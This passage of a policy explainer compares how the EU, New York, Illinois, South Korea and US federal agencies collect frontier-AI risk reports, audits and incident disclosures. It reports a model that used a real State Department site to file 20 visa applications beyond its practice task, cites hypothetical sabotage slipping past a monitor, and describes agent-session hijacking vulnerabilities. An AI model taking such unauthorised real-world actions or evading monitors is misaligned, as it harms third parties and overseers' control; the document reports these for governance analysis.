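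OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, but their answers aren't public. In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was assessing the answers and had so far only sent requests for information. Bloomberg also reported that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

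Any case over the incidents themselves may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research. If it does not, the Commission may be unable to fine either company for the intrusions. It could still seek a fine if a company had given misleading answers, although the company might dispute whether the Commission had the right to ask.

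### The letter about self-declarations

In November, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they argue that the EU's most demanding rules rely on companies' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for example by checking how much computing power companies use and whether their test results are accurate. They also urge the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, removal of models from the market and fines, as needed.

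The criticism fairly describes Model Reports, since companies choose most of the tests and the outside evaluators. The threat of a fine discourages false statements, but it does less to stop a company from using a test that is honest but too easy, since the company can report the result accurately.

The Commission hasn't publicly agreed that the system depends on trust. In September, Regnier insisted that the Act was "fully enforced" and pointed to the power to evaluate models. He is right that the law doesn't require officials to take a company's word. But the letter is mainly about capacity, and officials can make little use of a legal right to inspect a model without people who know how to test it.

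### Capacity to read and test

In May 2026, the Commission still depended on companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI had offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, The Decoder reported. Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). Regnier said that once its powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Claude Mythos if needed, IAPP reported.

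By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. The new powers may have encouraged the companies to cooperate, but it isn't clear that the Commission had to use them. Officials learn more from these tests about the models' hacking skills than about other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

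The AI Office's summer hiring round was for 40 technical, legal and operational posts dedicated to enforcing the Act, with applications open until September 8, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act Explorer*. Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other firms' models. It is unclear how many of the new staff have started work, or how many will handle Model Reports.

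The AI Office will probably find Model Reports much easier to read than to check. If ten companies each sent four new or updated reports a year, the office would receive 40, or roughly one every six working days. If it ran one evaluation for each report and spent the Code's usual minimum of 20 business days on it, the work would take 800 team-days a year, enough to occupy about four teams full time. Evaluating each of the Code's four named risks separately would take about 15 teams.

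The AI Office doesn't need to check every report closely. It could concentrate on the most capable models and the least convincing arguments, and hire outside experts for some of the tests. But to choose well, it would need enough specialists to recognise a weak test from the company's description of it.

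## Submission duties in New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York and Illinois copied most of California's SB 53, including the requirement that companies submit confidential summaries of risk from models they use internally. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. New York gave officials more freedom to act on a summary, and Illinois added an outside auditor who can check whether a company sent one. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which was written separately, has applied since January 22, 2026. It requires companies to send the science ministry the results of their risk management, though the ministry may not have received any yet.

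### New York: registration with DIGIT

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 on the understanding that the Legislature would revise it. She signed the revision on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The revision, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the first version and defines frontier models, large frontier developers, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost exactly as California does.

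The act covers only frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model that a company trains and uses solely in San Francisco might therefore fall outside it until the company's New York staff or customers start using the model.

Filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reports that DIGIT's first full-time hire is Marc Gilman, a former compliance executive who will lead the work on the RAISE Act. Other department staff were already helping, and the state expected to hire more.

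A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of DIGIT's costs. The statement must name three contacts and the company's main owners, which for a private company means anyone who has owned 5% or more at any time in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

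After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to owe the statement. The more useful part of registration may be the list of filers that DIGIT must publish. New Yorkers will then know which companies the summary duty covers. California doesn't require anyone to publish such a list. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted on November 12 that the state had not yet named any companies.

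### What DIGIT receives, and who else may see it

New York requires large frontier developers to send DIGIT a summary every three months of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The act, like California's, requires only summaries of assessments that the company has made, though news coverage has described this as a duty to submit quarterly assessments.

In New York, a developer may request a different reasonable filing interval, but DIGIT has to agree to it. If Larkfield, the invented developer from the earlier examples, wanted to file once a year, DIGIT could refuse, whereas California's OES has no stated power to do so.

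DIGIT must take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to staff "authorized to know" the information. California's wording is slightly stricter, requiring necessary precautions and a specific need to know. New York is also much clearer about sharing. DIGIT may send a summary to other government bodies, taking into account matters such as continuing risks and the need to coordinate. It must consider sending summaries to the state's Attorney General where appropriate.

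Suppose Larkfield reports in its summary that one sabotage attempt in 40 still gets past its monitor. DIGIT could forward the summary to the Attorney General, who could compare it with the safeguards Larkfield promised in its published framework. California's law doesn't clearly let OES do the same.

The act doesn't restrict sharing to bodies within New York. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. But New York can exempt a shared report only from its own public-records law. A state that received one would need its own exemption, or anyone who requested the report there might be able to get it.

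New York's own exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. Section 1421 deals mainly with documents that companies publish. A journalist could therefore argue that the exemption doesn't cover the summaries, but a court would probably disagree, because section 1422 requires DIGIT to set up a way to submit them "confidentially" and the exemption would otherwise have very little effect. The state's general exemption for trade secrets would also protect part of a summary. The Legislature could easily correct the section number, which might make companies more willing to be frank.

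Like OES, DIGIT must review incident reports but has no stated duty to review summaries. From January 1, 2028, it must report annually to the Governor and legislative leaders. Unlike California's annual report, New York's must go beyond incidents and include any information that DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT could use the report to describe what it has learned from summaries, if it didn't reveal trade secrets or endanger security.

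### DIGIT's power to make rules

Section 1429 may be the largest change from California's law. It authorises DIGIT to make rules to carry out the act and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". DIGIT could use this power to specify what a summary must contain, which SB 53 leaves to the company. For example, a rule might require companies to report the counts from each test and to give notice if they made no assessment in a quarter.

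The limits of DIGIT's rulemaking power are less certain. The section gives examples of further requirements, including providing follow-up information after an incident and sending safety frameworks to the office. A rule requiring the full assessment behind a summary would fit the section's wording, but a developer might object that the Legislature had deliberately asked for less. A rule on near misses, such as an escape that injures nobody, would face a similar objection because the act defines the incidents that companies must report. In September, Hochul said her administration was considering further safety measures but announced no specific rule.

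New York's act does not expressly let DIGIT demand answers about a particular summary, test a model or order a company to stop using one. The contacts named in a disclosure statement are responsible for receiving officials' questions, but the act does not expressly require the company to answer them. DIGIT therefore has far weaker powers than the European Commission, even if it writes demanding rules.

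### The 72-hour rule and New York's penalties

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. This period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from delaying the deadline by prolonging its investigation. New York also copied California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

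In the earlier example, Larkfield discovers an incident on October 20, 2027. It would have to report the incident to New York by October 23 and to California by November 4. But New York's shorter deadline applies to the same narrow list of events as California's, so New York probably wouldn't have required a report of the Hugging Face intrusion either.

As in California, companies may instead follow a designated federal rule on incident reporting, but New York also requires them to send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities.

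The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If every missed summary counts as a violation, a company that skipped four would face at most $10 million, compared with $4 million in California. The penalties also cover false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so smaller developers must report incidents but face no stated penalty if they don't.

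EconoTimes reported that Attorney General Letitia James created a unit on November 17 to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and that the unit was still hiring. New York's frontier AI law, unlike those of California and Illinois, has no whistleblower protections. The unit may therefore have to rely more on DIGIT for leads, and employees may have to rely on general labour law for protection.

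New York's original RAISE Act bill required outside auditors, but a later amendment removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0 would bring back independent audits, using state-licensed auditors, and could limit the computing power available to AI companies.

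### Illinois: the private summaries

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Large frontier developers must register with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) from January 1, 2027, on much the same terms as in New York but with yearly renewal. They must report critical safety incidents to both IEMA-OHS and the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

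They must also send IEMA-OHS a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This duty begins in January 2027 because the act gives no later starting date for it. The default interval is again three months. To use a different schedule, a developer must write to both IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General. The act adds "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which could apply to the schedule or only to updates to it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads the phrase as requiring the agency's agreement to the schedule, which is the safer assumption for a company.

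The Illinois act doesn't require companies to publish and follow a safety framework until January 1, 2028. In the act's first year, a company must give the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, but Illinois law doesn't require it to have a framework that commits it to carrying out any. This matters little for a company also covered by California's law, which already requires a framework.

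The rules on access resemble California's, and the act exempts the summaries from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The exemption cites the correct subsection, unlike New York's.

The confidentiality rule binds the Attorney General as well as IEMA-OHS, so the drafters seem to have expected the Attorney General's staff to see some summaries. But the clause on passing documents to the Governor, legislators, the federal government and other state agencies mentions only incident reports. Illinois therefore leaves much of the same doubt as California about whether summaries can be shared. However, the Illinois Attorney General will know about any special schedule, and will therefore know when to ask whether a summary has arrived.

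IEMA-OHS has no stated duty to review the summaries and no power to demand the assessments they summarize. Its first yearly report is due by January 1, 2029. Like New York's report, it may include anything the agency considers relevant to frontier model safety.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

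The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires companies to publish and follow a framework, report publicly on new models, avoid false statements and send summaries of their internal-use assessments. An auditor should therefore notice if a company made an assessment in March and never sent IEMA-OHS a summary, or sent one that left out the worst result. In California, such an omission might be discovered only if an employee reported it. The Illinois audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a different section.

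The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the act doesn't define "internal controls", so early audits may vary considerably.

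This partly answers the complaint that SB 53 relies on companies' word. But an auditor checks whether a company has followed a framework that the company itself wrote. If Larkfield's framework let managers accept any risk they consider reasonable, one miss in 40 would comply with it, and ten in 40 might too. The act does not require the auditor to say whether a model is safe enough to use.

### Where the audit report goes

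Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the act again allows the company to redact it.

| Document | State officials | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary | IEMA-OHS receives it | No access through public-records requests |
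| Underlying risk assessment | No stated right to it | No access |
| High-level summary of the audit | Can read it online | Can read it online |
| Redacted audit report | Receive a copy | Can read it online |
| Full audit report | No stated right to it | No access |

The company may remove trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

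The act nevertheless exempts full audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state receives them. A company might volunteer them, or the Attorney General might obtain them in an investigation. The exemption does not give officials a right to the documents.

This arrangement has a security advantage, since a thief who broke into IEMA-OHS would not find every developer's full audit. But it also has a considerable drawback, because an auditor paid by the company may end up knowing more than the Attorney General who enforces the act. The Attorney General will have to decide whether a redacted paragraph concealed a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold a document from officials who must keep it confidential anyway, and the EU doesn't accept them as a reason to redact a Model Report.

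Failing to commission an audit is itself a violation. As in New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue.

Illinois also treats federal substitutes differently from California and New York, where a qualifying federal rule can replace only incident reporting. In Illinois, a company that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with "this Act" to the extent that it meets that standard. Federal rules could therefore replace the summaries too, though Morrison Foerster reads the clause as covering only requirements that correspond to federal ones. The federal standard must include independent audits, so a law that required only disclosure would not qualify.

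### South Korea's Article 32

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, a broad AI law, covers the most powerful systems. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout such a system's lifecycle, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials described these duties as a world first, although the EU's similar duties had taken effect the previous August.

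The law leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives it as at least 10^26 operations, virtually the same as California's. This figure is a total, although the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as operations per second. Korea calls systems that reach the threshold "high-performance". The act has a separate category of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in sensitive public services, and a system can fall into both.

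In South Korea, exceeding the computing threshold of 10^26 operations may not be enough for a model to qualify. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice from the ministry that combined the threshold with further criteria about risk. If the final criteria work in the same way, a developer whose model exceeded the threshold could still argue that the model posed too little risk. The draft also covered how companies should assess and reduce risks, manage incidents and report on time.

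Unlike SB 53, Article 32 directly requires companies to carry out the assessment as well as submit its results, so a Korean official could object if a company had not done one. But Korean officials may learn less about unreleased models. The act applies to foreign companies when their conduct affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A model that staff use only inside an American laboratory might have no such effect until its release, even though the duty covers the model's whole lifecycle once it applies.

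Foreign companies above certain sizes must appoint a representative in Korea, whose tasks include submitting the Article 32 results. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, a company can meet the threshold through total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or a daily average of a million users in Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named OpenAI and Google as likely to need a representative.

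The ministry can investigate suspected violations, require documents, inspect a company's premises and order it to stop or correct a violation. These powers go further than those of DIGIT or IEMA-OHS. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000 at the same exchange rate, which is much less than in the American states. A company risks a fine for disobeying an order, so a company that missed a submission would first have the chance to correct the violation. For a large developer, losing the use of a product in Korea would be a much more serious threat than the fine.

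In September 2025, the ministry promised to defer these fines for at least a year and to offer companies advice and financial help in the meantime. The grace period, counted from the day the law took effect, lasts until at least January 22, 2027. Companies must still comply with the law's duties during that time.

It is less clear who would read a submission after it reached the ministry. The act also provides for an AI Safety Institute, which could supply the technical expertise to assess submissions, but Article 32 names only the ministry as the recipient. If a member of the public requested a submission, officials could probably withhold business secrets under Korea's general disclosure law.

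No Article 32 submission appears to be on public record. In January 2026, Korean officials believed that no existing model met the standard, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Singer and Phillips-Robins had already cited estimates in 2025 that several models had passed 10^26 operations. The risk criteria might explain the difference, or the ministry might not have accepted outside estimates of figures that companies seldom publish. The officials' belief was plausible at the start of the year, but it becomes less so with each new generation of models.

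### One document for three states

For now, a company could write one internal-use summary and submit it to California, New York and Illinois, though through three separate channels. All three states define catastrophic risk the same way, set a default interval of three months, and let the company decide what the summary contains.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | OES | DIGIT | IEMA-OHS |
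| Summaries required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Schedule other than quarterly | Developer notifies OES | DIGIT must agree | IEMA-OHS must agree, on the likelier reading |
| Power to set contents by rule | None stated | Yes | None stated |
| Express power to pass summaries on | None | Yes | None |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, also to the Attorney General |
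| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

If DIGIT makes rules about what the summaries must contain, a company could follow them in all three states. California and Illinois would then receive more detailed summaries without changing their own laws. The company could also send those two states a shorter version, since neither would require the extra detail.

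The same approach works for incident reports, because the three laws require the same basic facts. A report that meets the 72-hour deadline will also meet California's. Safety frameworks need slightly more care. They must cover the same topics, but California and Illinois require a company to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company that did almost nothing about internal risk would find New York's description harder to write truthfully. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless calls the California and New York frameworks identical. Illinois also requires the risk assessment summaries in public reports on new models to be machine-readable.

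Companies can't combine the registrations, and only Illinois requires the audit. But officials in the other two states can read the published version, and if an auditor finds that a company ignored its framework, that could lead to a case in all three.

A shared summary also exposes the company to more enforcement, because one misleading sentence in it could violate three laws. If Larkfield missed four quarterly filings in every state and each counted as a separate violation, its maximum penalties would total $24 million, or about 3.4% of its 2026 revenue.

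Larkfield's lawyers would have to write the shared version assuming that New York might forward it to an attorney general. They might therefore remove everything the laws don't require, and OES would then receive a vaguer document because of a power that only DIGIT has. DIGIT could prevent this by specifying what the document must contain, so its first rules are important well beyond New York.

In February, before Illinois acted, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that California and New York had converged closely enough that developers did not yet face a substantial extra burden. That still seems right for the summaries, since sending one three times takes little more work than sending it once. It is less true of the Illinois audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that small disagreements over definitions and scope have often obstructed legislation. Congress could also make the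 comparison moot. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, complains that a leading federal proposal would broadly override state AI laws.

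## The US federal government: from ordered reports to voluntary sharing

The federal government required reports from AI developers before any state did. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Department to collect safety-test results from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Since then, developers have shared their findings with federal agencies by agreement or on request.

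### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Biden based the demand on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to collect information from companies, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey defence suppliers. Critics objected that Congress hadn't meant the act for continuous oversight of a commercial technology. No court settled the point before Trump revoked the order.

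Companies had to report any current or planned training of such models and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who held the models' weights and how the weights were protected. They had to send the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous, and describe their response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on testing, companies had to send the results of any tests they had already run on a few dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and self-replication. As under SB 53, a company that ran no tests had no results to send.

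In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would notify BIS if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS could ask for clarification within a further seven days. It thought the rule would affect no more than 15 companies.

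Under this rule, officials would have decided what a report contained, while SB 53 leaves that to the company. They would also have learned of a model much earlier. A developer planning to start training in September would have had to notify BIS by April 15.

Section 705 also barred officials from disclosing a company's information if the company had asked for confidential treatment, unless the President determined that withholding it was contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully broke this rule risked a year in prison, as did a company executive who wilfully refused to report. But the order gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a company from releasing a model, whatever the test results.

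The department started asking for reports before the rule was final. In January 2024, the White House announced that it had used the act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems, and BIS said later that year that it had run a pilot survey. BIS doesn't appear to have published the answers or the number of companies that replied. Few if any models had passed 10^26 operations by then, so the companies may have written mostly about their plans and computing clusters.

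BIS never finished the rule. Trump's revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try again to require reports if Congress keeps renewing the act.

### Testing by agreement

The main federal channel is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and CAISI has renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

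Under these agreements, a developer mainly gives CAISI access to a model, often before release and often with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's staff can then measure the model's capabilities themselves, so they depend much less on the company's account than a California official who receives a summary. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

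However, access to a model doesn't reveal how the company uses it. A tester could find that Larkfield's model B is good at hiding harmful code, but the test wouldn't show which of Larkfield's training systems B can change or how much of B's code people review. CAISI would need the company's own risk assessment to learn that, and developers have no general duty to supply one.

NIST's announcement contains no terms on who owns the findings or who may publish them. Federal laboratories often use a standard contract called a cooperative research and development agreement. It requires the agency to keep the partner's trade secrets confidential and allows the agency to withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years. NIST hasn't announced whether the CAISI agreements take this form.

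Both the government and the companies have published some results. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. Combined with another technique, the vulnerabilities let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That month, CAISI also published an unfavorable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without an agreement because anyone can download them. Most of the 40 or so evaluations don't appear to have a public report.

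Britain's AI Security Institute works in much the same way. It tests models that companies choose to provide, and it can't block a release. In May 2024, it published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, without identifying the companies that had made them.

### What officials can do about a worrying result

CAISI can tell the developer about a danger and warn other agencies, but the agreements don't appear to give it a veto. Much of the government's influence seems to come from outside CAISI. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government systems, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement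 to a secret regulatory regime.

VandeHei didn't name the models or the legal authority for rejecting them. A developer may have withdrawn a model because officials asked, for example if it wanted federal contracts. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that technology companies were offering ideas to keep receiving those contracts. Lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

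The White House also announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models that month but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials treat two companies' models alike. The EU's formal powers to restrict or withdraw a model are much harsher, but the Commission must follow published rules when it uses them, and a company can challenge its decision in court. An American company that gives in to a private request has no formal decision to appeal.

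Officials have also tried to control who else can test a model. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). The accord calls for each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee this work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.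 Trump called it morally binding. The auditors report to the company's directors, so a company could carry out all four measures without sending the government anything.

In October, an Anthropic disclosure prompted officials to ask for more. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

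Trump's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this the task force's first "action". Its leaders then warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). "Immediately" therefore has no legal definition, and a company that waits faces no stated penalty.

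At its first meeting, on October 15, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The members discussed no new laws or rules. They have until February 12, 2027, 120 days after that meeting, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published practices, also voluntary, for handling incidents during training.

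Companies deciding whether to volunteer bad news have received mixed signals. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that the administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, so a developer might worry that a frank report would become evidence against it. The task force later urged agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to a summary of a think tank's newsletter in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But this recommendation was for victims of AI-driven cyberattacks, so it would have helped Hugging Face more clearly than OpenAI. It also wouldn't prevent a private lawsuit.

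### Bills and the threat to state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute or executive order appears to require developers to send the government their assessments of catastrophic risk. The most far-reaching proposal for compulsory sharing is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and supply code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Larkfield's penalty would exceed SB 53's maximum for a single violation on the second day. The bill doesn't appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

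The administration has put more effort into limiting state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court, an agency with the right powers, or Congress. SB 53 remains in force, and New York and Illinois are still preparing for January 1.

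Congress could pre-empt (displace) state law in very different ways. It could replace the three states' summaries with one federal report, which might go to officials better able to understand it. Or it could bar states from regulating frontier models and set no federal rules instead. An American developer could then still owe the EU a Model Report while owing no risk assessment to any government in the US. A federal process for reporting incidents would be a smaller change. Under SB 53, it could replace California's incident reports only if OES found its standards strict enough.

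### The cryptography warning

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, and in 2026 AI models became good enough at mathematics to threaten some of it. Developers reacted differently depending on whether the affected system was in use. In July, Anthropic openly published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

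The companies shared later discoveries with the government privately. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. These conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The companies hadn't broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

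The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request when Faisal summarized the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). According to VandeHei, it is unclear whether every company complied.

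On December 2, the NSA said publicly that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptography now in use, as quoted in PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies backed the call.

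Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They did not name any algorithms, and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when".

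Officials gave the public two different impressions of the danger. On December 2, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a notice quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

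Both may be accurate. An adversary can store encrypted messages today and read them years later, so a weakness that poses no immediate risk to bank accounts can already matter to a spy agency that must keep secrets for decades. But outsiders could not work this out without knowing which algorithm was affected. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while investors tried to make sense of the warnings. Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic-curve mathematics, and the companies' statement leaves open whether the weaknesses affect that mathematics.

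The episode is the clearest public example so far of what a government does with a private warning from AI developers. American officials issued a general alarm without the details an attacker would want, helped decide what the companies would reveal, and tried to slow the work that had produced the warning. They did not need to invoke a statute for any of this. The closest law is probably the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government keep a patent application secret, but it can't be used against a company that doesn't apply for a patent.

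Whether a pause was wise depends on who else could make the same discoveries. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work, VandeHei reported, and a pause would leave less to steal. The companies replied in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. If Goldwasser is right, a long pause would mostly delay defenders. A short one could still be useful by giving the companies time to tighten their security, which they say they have already done.

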